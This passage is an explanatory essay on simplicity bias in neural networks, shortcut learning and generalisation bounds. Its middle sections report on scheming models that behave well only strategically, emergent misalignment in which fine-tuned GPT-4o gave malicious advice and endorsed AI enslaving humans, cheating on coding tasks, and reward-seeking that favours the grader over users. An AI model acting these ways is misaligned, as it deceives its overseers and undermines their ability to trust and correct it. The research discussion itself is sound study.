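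They then trained new networks on the full data and shuffled one feature at a time in the test pictures to see which the networks relied on most. In the first experiment, the networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when data were plentiful. In the second, they relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then shifted to the watermarks as the data increased further. The theory predicts sudden changes, but these were gradual, though centred on the predicted dataset sizes. The researchers repeated the comparison with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks. The networks abandoned noisier shortcuts with less data, and needed more data to switch to the watermarks when there were more of them. The correlation between predicted and observed switch points was 0.976.

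This is good evidence that the trade-off governs which feature a network uses, at least in small networks with clearly separate features. But the "length" of a rule here measures how slowly the same kind of network learns it. Parity, which has a short program but is hard for networks to learn, would count as long. The result therefore doesn't show that networks favour short programs in any language chosen independently of the network. The prediction still isn't circular, because the researchers measured each feature alone and predicted what happens when the features compete.

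Marty and colleagues also point out that a rule using a complex feature, such as shape, should need fewer new bits if the network has already learned about that feature from other data during pretraining.

### Tasks that need complex functions

Sometimes the intended function is itself complex, and a bias towards simplicity makes it harder to learn even when no shortcut is present. Similar photographs usually show the same thing, but in a table of electricity prices, the output may change abruptly between Friday and Saturday, although the input has changed by only one step.

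*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* measured the mismatch by learning a new activation function for each task. The function was a chain of about 50 straight segments. In each round, an inner loop trained a fresh network with the current function, and an outer loop then adjusted the segments' heights to reduce the error on data that the network had not seen. The paper measured a trained network's complexity by moving in a straight line from one training example to another and adding up all the rises and falls in the output.

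On 16 tables of real-world data, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which predict by applying a series of yes/no tests to single columns. Networks with learned activation functions matched the trees. Learning a separate function for each column worked best, and produced the sharp boundaries typical of trees. No single level of complexity was best for every table, and the simple ReLU networks did well on some.

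For image classification, a search for activation functions found ones close to those already in common use. But when the network had to output the class of the same images as a number, learned functions clearly beat ReLU, and the more complex networks were more accurate. For modular arithmetic, a suitable activation function made networks generalise about ten times sooner. One function learned on 22 arithmetic tasks together raised average accuracy from 19.9% with ReLU to 61.5%.

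Another experiment used pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR10 photograph, both of which predicted the label. The ReLU network used only the digit. With an activation function chosen to favour the photograph, the network relied more on the photograph, but after enough further training it relied mainly on the digit again. The architecture therefore influences which shortcut a network takes but does not fully determine it.

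The activation functions differ in more than complexity. On one image dataset, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions had the same measured complexity but different accuracy.

### Penalising complexity directly

If simplicity usually helps, one could measure it during training and add it to the objective. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, using a quantity they call effective degree. They fit a sum of standard polynomials of rising degree to a network's output along the straight line between two inputs. Then they multiply the size of each polynomial's coefficient by its degree and add up the results. An output with a coefficient of 0.5 for degree 1 and 0.1 for degree 3 has an effective degree of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The network's effective degree is the average over many pairs of inputs.

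Across 27 training configurations of an image classifier on CIFAR10, effective degree tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than weight size or the sharpness of the loss around the solution did. In a network that grokked modular division, effective degree rose during memorisation, peaked near the point where the loss on new examples dropped, and then fell. The weights grew throughout because the researchers used no weight decay. So the network's function became simpler while its weights got larger, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' experiment the weights shrank as the circular mechanism took over.

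Effective degree changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it. The table shows accuracy in per cent with and without the penalty.

| Test | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small vision transformer | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| ImageNet, standard training recipe | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet, stronger recipe | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Five altered versions of ImageNet, pretrained model | 53.7 | 55.3 |
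| Digit and vehicle pictures | 99.85 | 99.90 |
| The same pictures, digits shuffled | 48.05 | 47.95 |

The penalty helped on ordinary images and on altered versions such as sketches, but training took up to twice as long. On three text tasks, the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. On Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle pictures, the penalty did not get the network to use the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues expected this failure, because the digit is the simpler feature and a penalty on complexity does not push the network away from it.

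Effective degree measures how much a function bends between examples. Parity bends a great deal even though it has a short program, so a short program does not guarantee a low effective degree.

### From shortcut features to unintended goals

Shortcuts also occur in reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to reward more likely. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, so running to the right earned the same reward as looking for the coin, and the agent learned to run to the right instead.

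Some researchers fear that advanced AI systems could acquire unintended goals in a way that is harder to notice. Evan Hubinger, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), and Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), examine versions of the following argument:

1. Training produces a model that plans its actions to bring about some outcome, which we can call its goal.
2. The model understands that it is in training, and that performing well now will help it achieve its goal later.
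3. A model with almost any long-term goal will then perform well in training, so the reward hardly distinguishes the intended goal from the others.
4. The inductive bias of training therefore determines which goal the model ends up with.
5. This bias favours goals with short descriptions, and some unintended goals are shorter than the intended one.

The conclusion is that training may well produce what Carlsmith calls a schemer, a model that behaves as intended only for strategic reasons. A second version of the argument replaces the fifth premise with the claim that only a few goals are the intended one or close to it, while a huge number of others would give a model strategic reasons to behave as intended. Training is therefore more likely to produce a model with one of those other goals.

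The step from the third premise to the fourth is sound. As with the half-filled table of 7-bit answers, something other than the data has to decide between candidates that fit the data equally well. The first two premises are about capable future models. The coin agent satisfies only a weak form of the first, and it ran to the right without understanding its training.

The fifth premise depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose the intended goal takes 50 bits to describe, there are 10,000 unintended goals of 60 bits each, and training picks a goal with probability proportional to 2^(−length). Each unintended goal is then 1,024 times less likely than the intended one, but together they are about ten times as likely. If the machinery for playing along in training takes another 20 bits to describe, the unintended goals together become about 100,000 times less likely than the intended one. Carlsmith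 thought the savings from a simpler goal would probably be small compared with everything else a large model has to store, and he noted that a schemer also has to spend effort working out how to behave. He still put the probability of scheming at about 25% for capable, goal-directed models trained by the usual methods.

### Whether the counting argument proves too much

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Almost all the functions that fit a training set do badly on new data, so if training tended to find the most numerous kind of function, networks would almost always fail to generalise. They often succeed, so we can learn little about what training will find by counting the possible functions.

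Against a plain count, this reply seems decisive, since the count gives the wrong answer in the one case where researchers can check it.

Hubinger answered that one should count the ways of implementing a model instead of counting functions. Simple functions have more implementations, so this count predicts that networks generalise, and it is close to Solomonoff's prior. The comparison with overfitting then no longer defeats the argument, but the count becomes a claim about simplicity. One has to show that unintended goals, weighted by how easily a network can implement them, outweigh the intended one. Mingard and colleagues could measure such weights for 7-bit functions by sampling random networks, but no comparable measurement exists for goals.

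Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate part that stores a goal, whose description could vary in length while everything else stayed the same. If a "goal" is only our summary of many learned habits, its length in English or any other code may have little to do with what training produces. Pretraining makes the comparison even harder, because a language model has already learned a lot about what people want. A goal that refers to this knowledge may take few extra bits, even though writing it out from scratch would take many. The same is true of unintended goals that appear in its pretraining text.

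### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Experiments on language models give some evidence about which behaviour training selects when two fit the data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.) Although these examples contained only code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious advice or stated that AI should enslave humans in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

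"Write insecure code" and "behave badly" both fit the training data, but "behave badly" doesn't have to specify when it applies. One could say the model learned the simpler rule. A control experiment is consistent with this reading. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same kind of code didn't make the model misbehave elsewhere. With that request in the data, "do what the user asks" fits the code just as well, and the model already followed that rule.

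Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and broad solutions using models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the broad solution. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Training can therefore reach the narrow solution, but doesn't do so by default.

The broad solution was more efficient than the narrow one, since it achieved a lower loss for a change of the same size to the model. It was also more stable, because random disturbances raised its loss less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model moved back towards the broad one.

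Efficiency is closer to the size of the weights than to description length, and stability is closer to the flatness that the local learning coefficient measures. Nobody has proved that either property is linked to program length in a fine-tuned language model. Both also depend heavily on pretraining. The broad direction influenced the model's predictions of ordinary text more than the narrow one, which suggests that the model already had a general representation of bad behaviour that fine-tuning could strengthen. In a model without one, the narrow solution might be easier to learn.

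MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that learning to cheat on the kind of coding tasks Anthropic uses in training can also make a model misbehave more broadly. Three measures prevented this wider effect, one of which was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. As with the security class, the model's actions stayed the same, but the most natural explanation of them changed. This supports the idea that models generalise from an explanation of the training data, but it doesn't measure how long the competing explanations are.

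### Why varied training favours general strategies

A strategy can also become more common during training because it is useful in many environments, whether or not it is simple. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the forces that make a behavioural trait, such as a tendency to cheat, more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments. An example is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

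A simplified calculation, separate from their framework, shows how this can happen. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, and each update multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in the current environment by 1.02. A general strategy starts out a million times less likely than a local habit that works in only one environment. If all 1,000 updates come from that environment, both grow equally and the general strategy stays a million times less likely. If the updates are instead spread evenly over 100 environments, each with its own local habit, each habit grows in only 10 updates, while the general strategy grows in all 1,000. The general strategy then gains a factor of 1.02^990, or about 330 million, over each habit and ends up about 330 times as likely.

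*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. Neither my kind of update rule nor the measured spread of a trait involves description length.

A general strategy may also be shorter to write down than 100 separate habits, in which case a simplicity bias would favour it too. Researchers could tell the two causes apart by keeping the general strategy fixed and varying only the number of environments in which it works.

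Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show whether variety in training caused the different results.

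Even a clear preference for the grader would not fully reveal the model's goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if reward-seeking is plausible, so are several similar motivations that carry different risks. A model that wants reward in the current task and one that wants training to reinforce its behaviour would act alike in most tests. To tell them apart, researchers need situations in which the two would act differently, just as they had to move the coin to find out what the game-playing agent had learned.

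## Whether simplicity explains generalisation

Even if every network preferred simple functions, it wouldn't follow that simple functions predict new data accurately. Tom Sterkenburg, Daniel Herrmann and Jan-Willem Romeijn argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that recent explanations of generalisation skip the step from simplicity to accuracy. Classical learning theory had a theorem for this step, they say, while the newer accounts appeal to simplicity without one.

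### Simple classes and simple models

The classical theorem is about whole classes of models. If a class has low capacity, then with enough data every model in it has about the same error on new examples as on the training examples, however complicated the individual models are.

A calculation by Goldblum and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose someone compares 100 million models on 20,000 examples that played no part in training them, and picks the best. By the standard bound for a finite class, the winner's error on new data exceeds its error on those examples by at most

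√((ln 100,000,000 + ln 100) / 40,000) = 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points, with 99% confidence. The formula contains the number of models and nothing about what they are like. They could all be tables filled in by coin tosses, and the guarantee would still hold, although the winner would be wrong about half the time.

A short formula can also define a large class of functions. The curves sin(αx) have a single adjustable number, α, but for any number of suitably placed points and any choice of yes/no labels, some value of α produces those labels.

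Networks that can fit random labels can represent a large class of functions, so newer accounts of generalisation depend on which function training picks. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn divide these accounts into three steps: training is biased towards some of the functions that fit the data, those functions are simple, and simple functions generalise. Experiments or proofs can support the first two steps. For the third, Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem about individual models comparable to the classical one about classes. Without such a theorem, calling the bias "Occam's razor" makes an assumption about the data look like a general rule of method.

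### Two codes for the same functions

The Occam bound is a theorem that limits the error of any model that fits the data, and the limit depends on that model's own description length. The claim that no theorem links the simplicity of individual models to generalisation is therefore too strong if taken literally. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn reply that such bounds are useful only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is again an assumption about the data.

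An example from Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, shows why this matters. The inputs and outputs are the numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps around at 19. In the training data, 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Two functions that fit are

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The product in f₂ is zero only at 4, 8 and 11, so the functions disagree on the other 16 inputs. At 0, for instance, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 9. f₂ expands to x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9.

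We define two codes. In code A, a 0 followed by 9 bits stands for one of the 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀, and a 1 followed by 17 bits stands for any of the 130,321 polynomials of degree up to 3. Code B is the same, except that its short codewords stand for the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀.

| Function | Length in code A | Length in code B |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 10 bits | 18 bits |
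| f₂ | 18 bits | 10 bits |

A learner that picks the shortest description chooses f₁ with code A and f₂ with code B, and the Occam bound holds for both codes. Suppose 100 training examples contain only the inputs 4, 8 and 11. With 99% confidence, code A bounds the error of f₁ at 11.5% and that of f₂ at 17.1%, and code B swaps the two figures. These bounds don't conflict, because a source that has produced only 4, 8 and 11 in 100 draws will rarely produce anything else. But they don't help decide what the output for 0 should be.

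Someone could have written down code B before seeing the data, and the bound would then be just as valid. The code looks rigged because its short codewords come from f₂, which Ebtekar and colleagues constructed to fit the data. Code A leads to good predictions if the true function is f₁, and code B does if it is f₂.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that other standard guarantees also do not depend on whether the functions are simple. If every function in a class of yes/no functions has its answers reversed wherever a fixed table of coin tosses has a 1, the new class has exactly the same capacity as the old one, because the reversal only rearranges the possible sets of labels. The same guarantees therefore hold even though simple functions have become random-looking ones.

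The Occam bound therefore justifies trust in a model that turns out to have a short description in a code fixed in advance, but it gives no reason to expect a short model to fit the data. Classical theory likewise doesn't guarantee that a small class contains a good model, so the old and new theories differ less sharply than Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn suggest. But they are right that the theory doesn't explain why real data should have short descriptions in the codes that suit neural networks.

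### Data with short descriptions

Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks generalise because real data have a lot of structure, much of it shared by very different kinds of data. Part of their evidence is that they could compress labels using trained networks. A network that gives every correct label a probability of 90% needs 0.15 bits per label, compared with 3.32 bits to list each label directly when there are ten classes. This saves about 158,000 bits over the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, so the network compresses the labels if its own description is shorter than that.

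They also proved a version of the no-free-lunch theorem in these terms. If the labels come from coin tosses and the dataset is large enough, then almost certainly no network of limited description length does appreciably better than guessing, even on the data it trained on.

Their most interesting experiment used convolutional networks, which suit photographs because they detect patterns among neighbouring pixels. The researchers gave them tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turning each column into a pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special relation to each other. The networks still predicted well. They also compressed well, and the resulting error bounds were close to the errors on test data.

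This bears on the problem of the two codes because nobody designed the code for these tables, yet it gave short descriptions of good models in several unrelated domains. A code built around an arbitrary cubic would be very unlikely to do that. The experiment doesn't show that the networks' bias is the best one for tables, and in other tests ordinary ReLU networks did worse than decision trees on tables.

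Goldblum and colleagues found a similar preference in language models. They generated number sequences from small formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and fell more steeply in larger versions of the model. Untrained copies of GPT-2 also produced short repeating patterns far more often than irregular sequences, so training text may not be the only source of the preference.

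Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn think the claim that the world is simple is too sweeping to explain much. The success of machine learning may be evidence for the claim, but then the claim can't also explain that success. They discuss two narrower possibilities. One is that people collect and organise data in ways that produce simple patterns, for instance by sorting photographs into ten clear-cut classes. The other is that the world is simple only in particular domains. The philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for example, argue that networks succeed on photographs because photographs have characteristic statistics, including correlations among many pixels and regularities that recur at different scales. This explanation is easier to test, because researchers can measure and alter these statistics. But it applies only to images, and "simple" may not be the right word for their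 statistics.

### Whether experience can justify the preference

Ebtekar and colleagues object to using past success to justify the preference for simplicity, though they don't dispute that real data and networks share structure. They argue that using old problems to find out which bias works on new ones is itself a learning problem, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it too. However many problems someone has solved, the answer to the next one could still be any possible function.

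They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature computes a fixed function on the numbers from 0 to 18 and survives the day only if its output for that day's input matches that of the right function, f₁. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every possible function equally often, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive those days also survives a fourth day with a new input, the same proportion as on the first day. Evolution can generalise only if some functions are more common at the start, such as those that simple molecular machinery can compute.

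Their own proposal is to favour accessible predictors, meaning those that a short program can specify using the information one already has. They represent this information, for instance all available software and a copy of the web, as an extra tape that a general-purpose computer can read. They then use Solomonoff's prior over programs for this computer.

This makes the choice of programming language less arbitrary. If someone already has an interpreter for another language, it is on the tape, and a program can use it by giving its location. The approach also distinguishes f₁ from f₂. A short program can identify f₁ after a single example, but a program that identified f₂ before seeing all three examples would need to contain information equivalent to them.

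The main theorem compares this predictor with any rival on any sequence of data. As with labels, a predictor's loss is measured in bits, and it is lower the more probability the predictor gave to what happened. The universal predictor's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most the amount of information about the data that is in the rival's code but not on the tape, plus a constant. If the rival's code contains the results of the next 1,000 coin tosses, the rival's loss is zero and the universal predictor's is about 1,000 bits. But the rival's whole advantage comes from 1,000 bits that nobody could have written down before the tosses. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program has almost no chance of producing such information by itself, even if it uses random numbers.

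However, the theorem only guarantees that the universal predictor does well relative to other accessible methods. On coin tosses, it is as good as any of them but is still right only half the time. The theorem gives a reason to use such a predictor if that were possible, but it doesn't explain why prediction works as well as it does.

The universal predictor's guarantee also depends on measuring error in bits. It fails if we count wrong answers instead, because there is a sequence on which the predictor's best guess is wrong every time, even though at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time.

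Nobody can compute the universal predictor, so its relevance to neural networks depends on how closely they resemble it. As evidence of a resemblance, Ebtekar and colleagues cite the measured bias of random weights, the result on narrow teachers and Jacot's work on circuit size. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the bias of random weights extends to all short programs, or how it affects practical training methods.

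### Every predictor is simple by some measure

In his paper on Solomonoff induction, Sterkenburg doubts that a link to it would add much to the explanation of generalisation. Any predictor that gives probabilities to sequences corresponds to a code in which likelier sequences have shorter codewords. Every predictor therefore has a bias towards simplicity as measured by its own code.

For example, suppose a predictor gives each bit a 90% chance of differing from the previous one. A code based on this predictor uses about 2.4 bits for 0101010101 and about 31 for ten zeros, before rounding up to whole bits. By this standard, the alternating string is much simpler than the constant one. A predictor that gives repeated bits a higher probability would reverse the ranking, and the mathematics does not establish either standard as the correct measure of simplicity.

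The same freedom weakens the claim that a network approximates Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg points out that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal computer and limits on its running time.

He also questions whether the preference for short programs is what makes Solomonoff's predictor good. The predictor is guaranteed to succeed in the long run because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and many other ways of distributing the weights would give the same guarantee. Any computable approximation loses this guarantee, because one can always compute a sequence in which the next bit is never the one the approximation considers more likely.

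Sterkenburg accepts that the bias Mingard and colleagues measured in random networks may be important. He regards it as a starting point and thinks we then have to ask which kinds of data suit it.

His argument shows that "networks prefer simple functions" is an empty claim until someone specifies a measure of simplicity, but the experiments are still informative. Lempel-Ziv complexity existed long before anyone applied it to the functions of random networks, and the probabilities of those functions could have turned out to be unrelated to it. When Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by enlarging the initial weights, the networks did worse on targets with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. That result supports an explanation based on the match between a particular bias and a particular kind of target, which can be stated without the word "simplicity".

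### Compressing real networks

The Occam bound gives a useful guarantee for a trained network only if someone finds a short enough description of the network. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) compressed networks of practical size with standard engineering methods and gave the first guarantees for such networks that were better than guessing. The paper calls its bounds "far from tight". Its ImageNet bound limited the error to 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing.

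Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, found much shorter descriptions of image classifiers. Their method restricts training so that the result is easy to describe:

1. Generate random starting weights θ₀ and a fixed random matrix P.
2. Train only a short list w of d numbers, and set the network's weights to θ₀ + Pw. The matrix spreads the d numbers over all the weights.
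3. Round each number in w to one of a few shared values, and continue training so that both the list and the shared values adjust to the rounding.
4. Write down the list in a code that uses fewer bits for the more common values.

Suppose d is 1,000, there are seven shared values, and each number in the list takes 2 bits on average. The list then takes 2,000 bits, and the shared values and their frequencies take 182. With 2 bits of overhead, the total is 2,184 bits. The best description for MNIST took 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits. Lotfi and colleagues tried different values of d, added a few bits to record the choice, and used the total length in a refined version of the Occam bound that allows training errors.

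The table shows the limits on error in per cent, with 95% confidence. In the third column, θ₀ comes from a network trained on a different set of images. In the fourth, it comes from a network trained on part of the same dataset.

| Dataset | Random starting weights | Pretrained on other images | Pretrained on part of the data | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 | 90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8 | 28.2 | 10.1 | 90 |
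| CIFAR10 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 | 90 |
| CIFAR100 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 | 99 |
| ImageNet | 93.5 | – | 40.9 | 99.9 |

The 16.6% for CIFAR10 that Wilson cites is from the fourth column. There, an ordinary network first learns most of the task from the first part of the data, and the description covers only the changes made afterwards. Lotfi and colleagues themselves say that such bounds explain little, because they mostly reflect how well the first network already did on the remaining data. The figure that covers everything the network learned is 58.2%.

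That is a weak guarantee, but the bounds depend on structure in the data, as an explanation should. When the researchers shuffled the CIFAR10 labels, the bound was 100% for every value of d. The network couldn't fit the labels with small values, and with large ones the description was longer than the training data. When they shuffled the pixels instead, convolutional networks became much harder to compress and lost their advantage over ordinary networks with the same number of weights.

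The bounds were also nearly the same with and without the randomness of small batches. For MNIST they were 11.55% with SGD and 11.20% with full gradient descent, and for one CIFAR10 network they were 74.68% and 75.3%. This agrees with the experiments on binary networks, where gradient descent didn't need that randomness to find good solutions.

Lotfi and others have since published bounds for large language models. Ebtekar and colleagues count these bounds among the signs that such guarantees can apply to practical networks.

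### What a compression bound explains

A bound below the error rate of guessing is called non-vacuous. It shows that a particular network has a description short enough to guarantee some success on new data from the same source, however many weights the network has. A test set gives a better guarantee. With 10,000 test images, the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, with 95% confidence. Compression bounds are therefore interesting mainly for what they might explain about generalisation.

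Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, argue that a tight bound needn't identify the cause of generalisation. They split the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues into two parts, the compressed network's training error and a penalty for its description length. The training error was large, and it grew towards the test error as they added data. The main term in the penalty, which reflects the description length, hardly changed. The bound therefore tracked the test error mostly because of the training error of a network that compression had made worse.

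The ImageNet figures are consistent with this criticism. The compressed network took 46.3 kilobytes, or about 370,000 bits. If a network of that size fitted all 1.28 million training images, the simple Occam bound would limit its error to about 20%. The actual bound is 93.5%, so the compressed network must misclassify a large share of its training images, whereas ordinary networks fit nearly all of them.

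The criticism about description length seems less serious. If d stays the same as the dataset grows, the description records the same number of values, so its length can hardly change. Lotfi and colleagues chose d to suit each task.

The Occam bound still doesn't explain why training finds networks with short descriptions. Lotfi and colleagues partly build the shortness in by letting training adjust only d numbers. Their results show that short solutions exist and that gradient descent can find them under this restriction. Ordinary training has no such restriction, and the bound doesn't cover the networks it produces. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better, and that a network might generalise without being compressible.

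Measures of simplicity based on the size of the weights have a different problem. Zhang and Louis trained an image classifier on Fashion-MNIST with the optimiser Adam and calculated its path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route through the network. On small training sets, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from around 0.1 to over 100,000 but barely changed the test error. If a small norm explains generalisation, the norm shouldn't vary by a factor of a million between networks that generalise about equally well.

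The measure that did best in their tests is based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, which they estimated with the infinite-width approximation. The resulting bound ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 in the right order of difficulty, followed the fall in error as the training set grew, and rose steadily as they corrupted more labels. This probability depends only on the architecture, the distribution of the random weights and the data, so it is a better candidate for a cause of generalisation than a description length found after training. For the same reason, it can't show what the optimiser contributes or account for useful features the network learns in training.
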